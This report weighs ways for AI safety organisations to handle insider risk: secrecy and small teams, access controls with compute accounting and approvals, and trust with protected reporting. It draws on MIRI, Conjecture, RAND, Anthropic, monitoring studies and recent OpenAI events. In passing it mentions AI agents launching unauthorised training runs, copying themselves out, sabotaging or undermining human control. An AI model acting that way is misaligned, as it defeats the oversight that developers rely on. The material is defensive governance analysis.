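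| | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Colleagues tolerate secrecy, but people who decline to publish pay a moderate personal cost | Some staff understand the need for secrecy and form a closed group with the leaders' approval | Everyone understands and agrees, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Staff encrypt their work, and members of the closed group sign non-disclosure agreements | All members pass screening like that for a government clearance, the code sits on machines cut off from outside networks, and even major governments would struggle to steal it unnoticed |
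| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI will not simply obey, and have hired people to work on it | The safety team does sound work that is not obvious, and leaders expect some difficulty | A technical lead with a proven record of deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects the task to be extremely hard and dangerous |

At the adequate level, the requirements apply to every member, so they become harder to meet as a project grows. One newcomer who has not passed screening, or who thinks the secrecy is silly, is enough to lower the project's grade.

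Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mergers. If a project whose staff have all passed deep screening joins one whose staff have only signed non-disclosure agreements, the combined project has unscreened people in the building, and its security is no longer adequate. Likewise, a closed project that merges with an open one becomes only a closed group within an open project. A safety organisation that takes on an entire team from elsewhere, or lends desks to visitors, therefore ends up with the weaker of the two standards.

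The rule is severe, because an unscreened colleague who cannot reach anything hazardous may do no harm. Yudkowsky guessed that a closed group inside DeepMind might be enough to save the world if it had trustworthy leaders, adequate security and the right mindset. He also wanted an adequate project to be two years ahead of everyone else, which would require many talented people. He holds that everyone with access must meet the standard, however many people that is.

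He set the standard so high because he expected that if an AGI project's code leaked, someone would use it to destroy the world. Even if only the key ideas leaked, he thought a careless group might need just a tenth of the labour to build an unsafe AGI. In the hiring rule, this makes H so large that almost any p is too high. A nonprofit that tests other people's models has less to leak and could reasonably accept a lower standard.

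### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI and Conjecture, an AI safety startup, have both published policies with a similar aim. These policies restricted the flow of information but not the number of staff, so neither directly tests staying small.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) introduced "nondisclosed-by-default" research, meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction the outlet had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

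MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment, and it could not tell in advance which insights would also make AI more capable. Some would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but does not make computers faster, but others might be like probability theory, which was central to the invention of modern machine learning. Staff had noticed that this worry inhibited them, and researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI hoped that secrecy would make its research faster as well as safer.

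The institute also expected substantial drawbacks. Outsiders would give less useful criticism, donors would find its work harder to judge, and it would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers. In the same announcement, it nevertheless recruited engineers and said it could relax its old demand for a very close fit in research taste. The policy also allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, an incoming researcher reports an agreement that his own agenda could be public. A commenter replied that the policy was meant to help researchers, and that no bureaucracy was needed for work that everyone involved thought should obviously be public.

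Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the main line of secret research had "largely failed". Nate Soares, who ran the institute, could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, and most of MIRI's other research remained undisclosed by default. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and by December 2025 it was unsure whether to hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more, partly because of its budget (MIRI, 2025). This history does not show that secrecy caused the failure, but outsiders could not examine the work while it was under way, so they could not have pointed out any flaw in the theory.

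Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as a technique for training models faster. It starts from the claim that "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is still only 74%.

The company responded by dividing the information. It classes every project as secret, private or public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with the people on a written list, and ideally nobody else knows that it exists. A private project is open to named groups, which can include other organisations. If five people share a secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it stays secret is 77%. Dividing the information reduces how much any one leak reveals, but the chance that at least one of the 30 people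 leaks something is still 79%.

Conjecture preferred not to hire people who struggle to keep secrets, but admitted that it did not have time to select perfectly and that applicants do not know themselves well enough to warn an employer. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who leaked intentionally, including senior leaders, but not people who made honest mistakes. Conjecture published the policy at the start of a trial, with quarterly reviews planned, so the document contains no results. One reader asked for an update after six months, but noted that Conjecture might be unable to give one without leaking something.

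These measures would limit leaks but could make unsanctioned experiments harder to find. Under Conjecture's policy, staff were not supposed to know what secret projects their colleagues had, so an unapproved project would look much like an approved one. They were also supposed to share information about secret and private projects by word of mouth where possible, which leaves an investigator with fewer records. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* instead recommends putting the best researchers in a single organisation that is open on the inside and closed to the outside. Colleagues there could see each other's work, but everyone would know every secret. That only makes sense if the organisation trusts all its members, so it gives a stronger reason to stay small than Conjecture's system does.

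### Blind spots, broad access and missing reviewers

People who agree to join a small and cautious group are likely to agree on much else. They may all overlook the same danger, or all conclude that a hazardous experiment is worth running, in which case an approval rule will not prevent it. Yudkowsky would reply that extra people do not help if they lack the right mindset, because someone with only ordinary caution cannot recognise a deeper level of it. That makes the group's judgement very hard for outsiders to check. In 2017 he thought that a project would essentially have to trust him or Soares to reach the adequate level, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a possible exception.

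Dissent is also riskier in a small field. Conjecture relied on the threat that anyone who leaked an agreed secret would permanently lose their reputation, and thought this threat was effective because so few people work on alignment. The same threat could discourage someone from reporting misconduct. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, says that fear was a large part of why she had written little in public about her time there. Her single account predates the 2018 policy, so it is not evidence about the policy's effects, but it does show that shared concern about AI does not guarantee that people will speak freely.

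Someone in a small organisation also usually ends up with access to nearly everything. At Conjecture, the chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the "infohazard coordinator". He could see every secret and private project, had the final word on who joined a secret one, and decided whether a leak was intentional. If he became an insider threat, he would be the most dangerous one possible. The policy partly protected against this by having his deputy judge any accusation against him, letting members of the affected project follow the process, and allowing the company to bring in outside reviewers. One commenter suggested that a second person should know all the secrets, mainly so that Leahy could discuss strategy with them. This would also help with oversight, but it would make a leak more likely. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that both do is about 90%.

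In the adequate project Yudkowsky describes, the technical leaders could keep a way to erase the project's disks ready in case the board decided to release the AI to the public, and the board would not object. Only the board's consent, based on mutual trust, makes these preparations a safety measure rather than sabotage by insiders.

Relying on a single coordinator can also limit how much work gets reviewed. Suppose all of Conjecture's hypothetical 30 staff worked on secret projects, each running 20 experiments a year as in the earlier example, and only the coordinator could see across the projects. If he spent one day a week on reviews, he could check about 46 of the 600 experiments, giving a detection rate of 6%, compared with 80% in the earlier 20-person example. Project members would notice some of the rest, but they are the people whose work needs checking.

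Slow answers are also a problem, because they tempt staff to go ahead without waiting. The commenter proposed that the coordinator should answer questions about sharing a private project the same day, and requests to add someone to a secret project within two days. Conjecture's policy, by contrast, required an employee who wanted to discuss a secret with a stranger at a social event to go through the process even if the chance would not come again. Conjecture described this delay as a feature. It also required every member of a secret project to agree before the project became private, which gave each of them the kind of veto that leads a committee to reject too much.

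### Work left to less careful groups

Staying small does not stop others from doing the work a group turns away. Applicants it rejects will find jobs elsewhere, possibly with less careful employers, and results it withholds may appear anyway. Yudkowsky had often heard this objection, and he lists the remark that someone else will publish the idea in six months as typical of token closure. He thought a careful project needed a reasonable lead to succeed, because making an AGI safe means giving up some capability, and six months is part of that lead. MIRI accepted that the longer it withheld a result, the more likely others were to waste effort finding it independently.

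The reply about lead time works for a project that is ahead of its rivals, but it is much weaker for a nonprofit that studies how models deceive. The nonprofit is not racing to build anything, and the harm from leaving its research undone (discussed in a later section) could outweigh the benefit of keeping it secret.

MIRI itself became less attached to secrecy. In 2022, in comments on Yudkowsky's document, one of the people who had prepared it for publication said MIRI was sharing more of its thinking because it had become less sure of the best path. He hoped to see hundreds of people try hundreds of approaches to alignment. He added that MIRI's own hiring was limited by a shortage of people with promising new ideas and of executives who could run projects independently. He did not mention insider risk as a limit on hiring.

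The best answer for supporters of staying small is probably that hundreds of researchers could still work in small groups. With the illustrative numbers from earlier, five organisations of 20 people, with ten reviewers between them, would together have 0.2 undetected experiments a year. A single organisation of 100 would have 0.84 with two reviewers, but also 0.2 with ten. In the model, then, splitting up helps only if people in small groups are less likely to run unsanctioned experiments, or if their colleagues are more likely to notice. Both are plausible, but Arnold and Yudkowsky offer no measurements of either.

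## The case for growing behind screening and access controls

Supporters of access controls want organisations to depend less on trust. A bank can employ cashiers without being sure they are all honest, because no cashier can open the vault alone. Similarly, a safety organisation could hire people it does not know well if none of them could do much harm alone. In the earlier model, access controls lower p by blocking some unsanctioned experiments, and lower H by limiting the harm most staff could do.

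Because access controls reduce H, a cautious organisation could limit hazardous access instead of headcount. Suppose its reviewers are fully occupied, p is 1%, and an undetected experiment by someone with access to hazardous models does 200 researcher-years of harm on average. The expected harm from hiring that person is two researcher-years for each year of work. If the same person without that access could do only 10 researcher-years of harm, the expected harm falls to a tenth of a researcher-year, and hiring them is easily worthwhile. The organisation could then employ 100 people and give hazardous access to 15 of them.

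### One experiment from request to deletion

Suppose the researcher from the weekend example works at a nonprofit with a full set of controls. She has tested her detection method on a small deceptive model and asks to repeat the test on the stronger model, which she would have to train to deceive.

She fills in a form that names the model, describes what she will do to it and lists what she wants to keep afterwards. A colleague assigns the request to a hazard class, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers one basis for such classes. They wrote it for a Google-supported taskforce on outside evaluators' access to closed models at RUSI, a British defence and security institute. They rate each type of access by how much it would help someone steal a model, tamper with it or cause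 other kinds of harm. Altering a model's internals is rated the highest risk overall, while sending queries and seeing evaluation results are rated the lowest. They describe the ratings as indicative and open to revision. On this scale, asking the strong model questions would be low-hazard, and fine-tuning it to deceive would be high-hazard.

Classifying experiments by hazard is worthwhile only if it speeds up the harmless work. If a fifth of experiments are hazardous, staff can carry out the rest under a standing approval for the project. Reviewers then have time to answer requests for the hazardous ones within two days instead of three weeks.

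The researcher's request needs a second person's approval. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, 20 people each had a 16% chance of mistaking a bad idea for a good one, which made it 97% likely that at least one would act on it. That chance would fall to 40% if each first had to persuade a different colleague, equally fallible and thinking independently, and to 15% if they all had to persuade the same colleague, because one correct refusal would stop everyone. An organisation should therefore name the approver for each hazard class and not let staff choose their own. A lone approver would also wrongly reject 16% of experiments that were as good as the example's idea was bad. A panel of three deciding by majority would make either mistake about 7% of the time, which may justify the extra hours for the most hazardous requests.

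If the answer is yes, the researcher gets only the access the job requires. She can fine-tune one copy of the strong model in an isolated workspace for two weeks, but she cannot download its weights or open models that belong to other projects. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its list of security plans from October 2024, which includes similar measures. Researchers would use tools that give them no direct access to model weights. Anyone who needed the weights would have to give a reason and get another employee's approval, and would then receive temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding but said that many of the measures were already in place.

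Under compute accounting, each approved project gets a number, an end date and a budget of computing time. The system that allocates processors starts a job only if the job lists a valid project number, a member of the project and a model that the approval covers. In the original story, the researcher had approval only for the small model, so her weekend job would not have started.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for AI agents. Developers should have robust tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. These tools might include monitoring and limits on the computing power for each experiment, and should be in place by the time that giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the developer's engineers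 and researchers. The proposals came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and nobody had tested them as a package. The paper's concern is unauthorised runs by agents, but a system that matches every run to an approved project would also stop unauthorised runs by people, provided that each agent's work carries the name of the employee responsible for it.

While the researcher works, the system records who ran what, on which model and data, and where the resulting weights went. It sends these records to tamper-resistant storage that neither she nor her manager can edit, ideally controlled by someone who does no research. If a deceptive model later turns up where it should not be, she can use the records to show that she did only what was approved.

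Reviewers later compare every finished hazardous experiment, and a random share of the rest, with what was approved. In this case they would check that she trained the model she named, used the data she described and kept only what she was allowed to keep.

After two weeks the researcher's access expires unless someone renews it. Expiry should be automatic because an old permission causes no visible trouble and is easy to forget. Hurel and colleagues found that access that outlasts its purpose makes every other kind of risk worse, as do stolen credentials. For outside evaluators, they recommend credentials that expire automatically and contracts that require data to be destroyed. When her access ends, the researcher deletes the deceptive model or enters it in a register with an owner and a review date, and a second person confirms this. If she leaves the nonprofit, it closes all her accounts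 the same day and asks the developer to do the same.

These steps would require her to fill in a form and wait two days. They cover the dangerous experiment from her weekend because the strong model it used exists only on systems that the nonprofit or the developer controls. They do not cover work on private machines.

### What screening can predict

Screening is meant to keep dangerous people out before any of these controls have to stop them. Employers normally check an applicant's identity, criminal record, education and work history, as Martin and Mercer describe. Some also look for serious financial or psychological vulnerabilities and for links to hostile groups. After hiring, employers can give colleagues confidential ways to raise concerns and use software that looks for unusual behaviour or data leaving the network.

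These checks establish facts better than they predict conduct. They can reveal a false name or an invented degree, which would help against people who join with hostile intentions, a minority of known insiders. The evidence on personality is weak. Martin and Mercer link narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) to only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour.

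Suppose that one applicant in ten scores high on such traits and that high scorers are twice as likely as the others to run an unsanctioned experiment, which is a generous assumption about the test's accuracy. If the average p is 1%, it is about 1.8% for the high scorers and 0.9% for everyone else. Rejecting all the high scorers would reduce the organisation's p by only 9%, and about 98 of every 100 people rejected would not have run an unsanctioned experiment that year. For screening to halve p, as supposed earlier, the rejected tenth would have to be eleven times as risky as the rest. According to Martin and Mercer, practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable signs of emerging insider risk.

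*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a RUSI commentary by Martin and Mercer, describes personnel security as an underdeveloped field of customs and practices, many of which have little solid basis in evidence. The commentary gives their own views, not RUSI's. Martin is criticising his own profession, since he used to run the British government body that is now NPSA. Without stronger evidence that screening works, an organisation should not relax its other controls just because its staff have passed, although the lack of evidence does not show that screening fails.

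The weekend researcher would have passed every standard check. A former manager might know whether she had ignored inconvenient rules before, so asking how she reacted to being refused something could be more useful than a personality test. Checks after hiring could also help, such as talking to someone whose project has just lost its funding or who has waited weeks for an answer to a request.

The law also limits how employers may screen applicants. In the United States, an employer that buys a background report needs the applicant's written permission, and must provide a copy before rejecting anyone because of it. Employers generally cannot ask medical questions until they have made a conditional offer, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. European data protection law allows employers to use criminal records only where national or EU law authorises it. Discrimination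 by national origin is generally unlawful in both the United States and Britain, so an organisation that fears foreign spies cannot simply refuse applicants from certain countries. A small nonprofit that hires in several countries would need legal advice before copying a government vetting form.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

US rules for nuclear weapons require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone could tamper with a weapon, and each must know enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. An AI laboratory would not meet that standard if the manager who signed off on an experiment could not understand it. The US military also screens people before they work with the weapons, then monitors them for drug or alcohol problems, illness and poor judgement, under its personnel reliability programme.

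No unauthorised nuclear detonation is known to have occurred, but this does not show which safeguards were responsible. Investigations of lesser failures are more informative. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Several people in succession had skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it, though their jobs required them to pass reliability screening.

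The arithmetic for a second approver assumes that people make mistakes independently. At Minot and Malmstrom, colleagues who should have checked each other had the same bad habits, so an approver from another team would be a better choice than a colleague on the same project.

Dangerous pathogens are a closer comparison, because the people who handle them are mostly researchers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before any trial. Officials then considered whether civilian laboratories should have a reliability programme like the military's. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national programme. It found too little evidence that such programmes reduce insider risk to justify the burden on research,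 and preferred to strengthen the culture of responsibility in laboratories. The government nevertheless later required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep monitoring them.

A panel of behavioural experts reviewed Ivins's records and reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the army could have discovered this history if it had looked. Asking more questions at recruitment would not have solved the problem, because nobody had followed up the information already available.

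### RAND's security levels and the developers' policies

Model weights need stronger protection than most research material. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, proposes five security levels, each described by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
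| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's scale of attackers places insiders at the third level, but an insider working for a foreign intelligence service can have the resources of a fourth- or fifth-level attacker. RAND recommended that developers keep copies of the weights on a small number of controlled systems and reduce how many people can access them. The scale was designed for theft, so it is of little help in assessing the risk of unsanctioned experiments. However, researchers without direct access to the weights will also find it harder to copy and modify them without approval.

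Google DeepMind has since used the levels to set security targets for its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and a similar level for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic aspires to these standards but does not commit to meeting them alone, arguing that if a careful developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

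Anthropic has also narrowed what it promises about insiders. Its ASL-3 security standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It explained in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved. Some of the employees best able to run a hidden experiment are probably sophisticated by any reasonable definition, so the standard would not cover them. A nonprofit with a much smaller security budget is unlikely to do better.

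Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, also contains an ambitious monitoring plan. Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state in its internal AI development. It would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. This would come closer to full monitoring than most safety organisations could manage. The plan is one of a set of roadmap goals that Anthropic describes as public goals on which it will openly grade itself, not as hard commitments.

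The same policy includes a stricter standard for the industry once AI can automate research. Under that standard, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not gain a significant ability to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. The small groups described earlier would fail the standard if their founders could see every project and approve their own work.

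Two other developers' frameworks cover insiders more briefly, at least in the passages that Delaney and colleagues cite. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards robust against misaligned models and against malicious actors inside or outside the company. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, describes possible safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. These passages contain little about how either company would stop an employee's unapproved training run.

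### What developers must report, and what they could

Laws have begun to cover the risks of models that developers use internally, but they contain few specific requirements about staff. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also review whether their safeguards are adequate before extensive internal use of a model, and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a developer with a weak policy on insiders could still comply if it described the policy accurately and followed it.

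The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI more explicitly commits developers that sign it to protect against insider threats, which it defines to include models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or test other models, and what security measures they use. The Code binds only signatories, but other developers must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which does not specify whether its duties on risk cover internal use.

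Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer argue separately about an insider's means, motive and opportunity. On means, the developer would test how much more an internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than models anyone can use. On motive, it would describe its background checks for high-risk roles. On opportunity, it would report how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters, in addition to the access counts mentioned earlier, and state which sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation. If new evidence invalidated the argument, the developer would send an update within 14 days. Delaney and colleagues would put all this in a confidential annex for the regulator, because a malicious employee could learn from a detailed account of the defences.

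*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose information including the approximate number and seniority of employees with access, any tiers of access, staff use policies and channels for reporting incidents. Developers could publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. A spy would learn very little from an approximate headcount, but outsiders could use it to ask why, for example, 2,000 people needed access to a model that 200 were testing.

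Both proposals would give outsiders evidence of a kind that companies have had little reason to publish. They would not show how many unsanctioned experiments the controls prevented, which is the figure most needed in this debate. A developer could estimate part of that figure by counting the jobs its compute accounting blocked and then checking how many were honest mistakes.

All these legal duties fall on developers. A safety nonprofit that tests their models has no comparable duty to report on its own staff, although a developer can demand controls as a condition of access.

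### The price of controls inside OpenAI

OpenAI's recent history suggests that controls are harder to add to an organisation that has grown without them. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters report on the company's security, weeks after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anybody with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, whose complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

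Some staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and came away thinking managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. According to one unnamed source, a senior executive had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers by August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. The report does not include the number of engineers or how long they would stay.

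OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed that this protection was working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The shared repository, it said, leaves out some of its code and the critical details of its models, such as their weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources confirmed the new restrictions.

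The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can guard its weights well and still let too many people read its code. The report relies heavily on anonymous sources and is mainly about theft, but one detail bears directly on research. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools for their work, including the isolated environments in which they stress-test models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems. The modifications were probably useful, and most may have been within the rules, but an approval system that covered only experiments would have missed them.

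Besides slowing work, access controls make research less open. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to maintain an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. A researcher who can see only her own project cannot spot a colleague's errors or borrow their methods. She is also less likely to notice an experiment that should worry her. An organisation can reduce this loss by restricting who can change models much more tightly than who can read about the work. However, some findings are hazardous in themselves, so reading about them has to be restricted too.

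### What a 20-person nonprofit could afford

A nonprofit with 20 staff cannot build SL4 security or monitor its network around the clock, but it could run a modest version of every stage described above. The hours below are illustrative, like the figures in the earlier model.

At the rates assumed earlier, the nonprofit would run 400 experiments a year, 80 of them hazardous.

| Control | Assumption | Days a year |
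|---|---|---|
| Hazard classification | Five minutes for each of 400 experiments | 4 |
| Second-person approval | Half an hour for each of 80 hazardous experiments | 5 |
| Compute accounting | Half a day a month to match bills to projects | 6 |
| Review | One day for each hazardous experiment and for a tenth of the others | 112 |

The total is 127 days, which is about two-thirds of one person's working year and roughly 3% of the staff's time. If p is 1% and reviewers recognise eight in ten unsanctioned experiments, the expected number of undetected hazardous experiments would be 0.008 a year, compared with 0.04 without review. Ordinary experiments would get much less attention, which is acceptable as long as the hazard classes are roughly right.

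Least-privilege access would take some work to set up but little to maintain. Commercial cloud services let customers create separate accounts for each project, cap spending, set expiry dates for access and send logs to storage that ordinary users cannot change. The nonprofit would need someone competent to configure these controls and someone outside the research team to hold the highest permissions. A board member or contractor could hold those permissions, although that person would become another insider.

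An AI safety organisation could afford to confirm candidates' identities, check their degrees, call former managers and, where the law allows, run a criminal record check. Psychological assessment would cost more and predict little. Briefly reviewing each person's access whenever they change projects would probably do more good than investigating them more deeply before they join.

The nonprofit should avoid holding the weights of a strong closed model if it can run the experiment on the developer's systems. The developer would provide the isolation, the logs and the expiry dates more cheaply than the nonprofit ever could. But the developer could also watch the research, and might restrict work that made its product look dangerous. A nonprofit that values its independence might accept this arrangement for closed models and keep its own computing power for open-weight ones.

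Independent approval is harder to arrange in a small office, where any second approver is likely to be a friend of the researcher and to want the paper to succeed. Two nonprofits could agree to judge each other's most hazardous requests, though more people would then know about them. If an organisation could start with only one control, compute accounting would be a sensible choice, provided that the system automatically refuses unapproved jobs, so that nobody has to find them later on the monthly bill. Such a system would have stopped the weekend experiment before the strong model learned to deceive.

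## The case for relying on trust, open dissent and outside assessors

Compute accounting would not have stopped the weekend experiment if the researcher had downloaded an open-weight model and rented the processors herself. A colleague might have stopped it by asking her on Friday how she meant to finish the paper. People who favour trust think an organisation learns most about its own work through conversations like this. Colleagues who feel free to speak mention things that look odd, and outside assessors with access ask questions that nobody inside has thought of. Most people who hold this view would keep some technical controls, but they object to surveillance so heavy that staff stop talking.

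The earlier model can illustrate what might happen if monitoring makes staff less willing to speak up. In the organisation of 100 staff, two reviewers find 16% of unsanctioned experiments and miss 0.84 a year. Suppose that three colleagues know each project well, and that each has an independent 30% chance of noticing an unsanctioned experiment and saying so. There is a 66% chance that at least one does, which reduces the number undetected to 0.29 a year. Now suppose new monitoring raises the reviewers' detection rate to 50%, but staff resent it and each colleague's chance of speaking up falls to 15%. The number undetected would be 0.31 a year, slightly more than before, even though the reviewers would find about three times as many experiments. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether real monitoring discourages people from speaking up to that extent.

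### Open plans, amnesty and protected reporting

Peer review of research plans takes the least effort of the methods that supporters of trust recommend. Before starting, researchers post a page that names the model, describes what they will do to it and lists what they will keep. Colleagues cleared for the subject comment within a couple of days. Their approval isn't required, but they pool what they know before anyone acts, which is one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest for the unilateralist's curse. A colleague might have told the researcher that someone had already tried her detection method on a strong model. If she had posted a plan for the small model, she would have found it awkward to present results from a different one.

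A no-blame route gives staff a way to admit a breach. The best-known example is in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others since 1976 and removed their names. The Federal Aviation Administration waives its penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, but it does not waive them for deliberate violations. A safety organisation that copied this scheme exactly would hear from careless staff but not from a researcher who broke a rule on purpose.

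Suppose a researcher deliberately runs an unapproved experiment to meet a deadline. To encourage her to confess, the organisation would have to forgive some deliberate breaches, which weakens deterrence. It could limit the damage by stopping her from benefiting from the breach. Anyone who confessed within 48 hours might keep their job, but could not use the result until the committee had reviewed the experiment like any new request. The researcher would then miss her deadline, so she would have less reason to break the rule in the first place. If concealment meant dismissal, she would still have a good reason to confess afterwards. This would work less well on someone who cared only about learning the answer.

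Protected reporting helps a colleague who finds a researcher's hidden folder before anyone else does. He may hesitate to report it because he likes her, needs her help with his own paper, or suspects that their manager knew. He needs to be able to tell someone outside that chain of command, perhaps a board member, and he needs a promise that nobody will punish him for an honest mistake. He also needs to hear what came of his report, or he may not make another.

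Hospital research supports the idea that people hide mistakes when they are afraid. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected well-led teams to have fewer recorded errors, but they had more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report and discuss them. Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson could not count the errors that nobody recorded. Still, a safety organisation that introduces an amnesty should expect to learn of more breaches, and should not take the increase as a sign that staff are behaving worse.

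### What monitoring does to staff

Electronic monitoring at work has small effects on average, and few are beneficial. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Daniel Ravid and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers and found no improvement in performance and a slight increase in stress, with a correlation of about 0.11. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was transparent and less invasive.

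Rudolf Siegel and colleagues (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Monitored staff were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more likely to do things that hurt their employer (0.09). The second correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in harmful behaviour, and it may exist because employers have more reason to monitor staff who already misbehave.

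An experiment can separate the two explanations. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. That half was more likely to cheat when they had the chance. Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. They also found that the effect was weaker when employees believed their employer treated them fairly.

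Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), tested a simpler form of control on students. A student playing a worker had 120 points and chose how many to give to a student playing an employer, who received double that number. The employer could set a minimum or leave the worker free to choose. Workers gave an average of 23 points when left free but 17.5 under a minimum of 10, and many took the minimum as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20, the gap nearly disappeared because the rule kept contributions up. Weak controls may therefore be the worst choice, since they offend people without constraining them much.

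Monitoring can also work as intended. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Identifiable theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%. But the software looked for a few known types of theft at the till, and an unsanctioned experiment is harder to detect because it looks much like an approved one.

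None of these studies took place in an AI laboratory, and none measured whether monitored staff become less willing to report a colleague, which matters most here. The average effects are much smaller than the halving in the example above, which suggests that a safety organisation can log its computing jobs openly without much harm to morale. Reading private messages may do more harm, because Ravid and colleagues link invasive monitoring to worse attitudes.

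### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation that included their personal phones. The dispute is about what they told an outside safety researcher and through what channel. Nobody has accused them of running an unsanctioned experiment.

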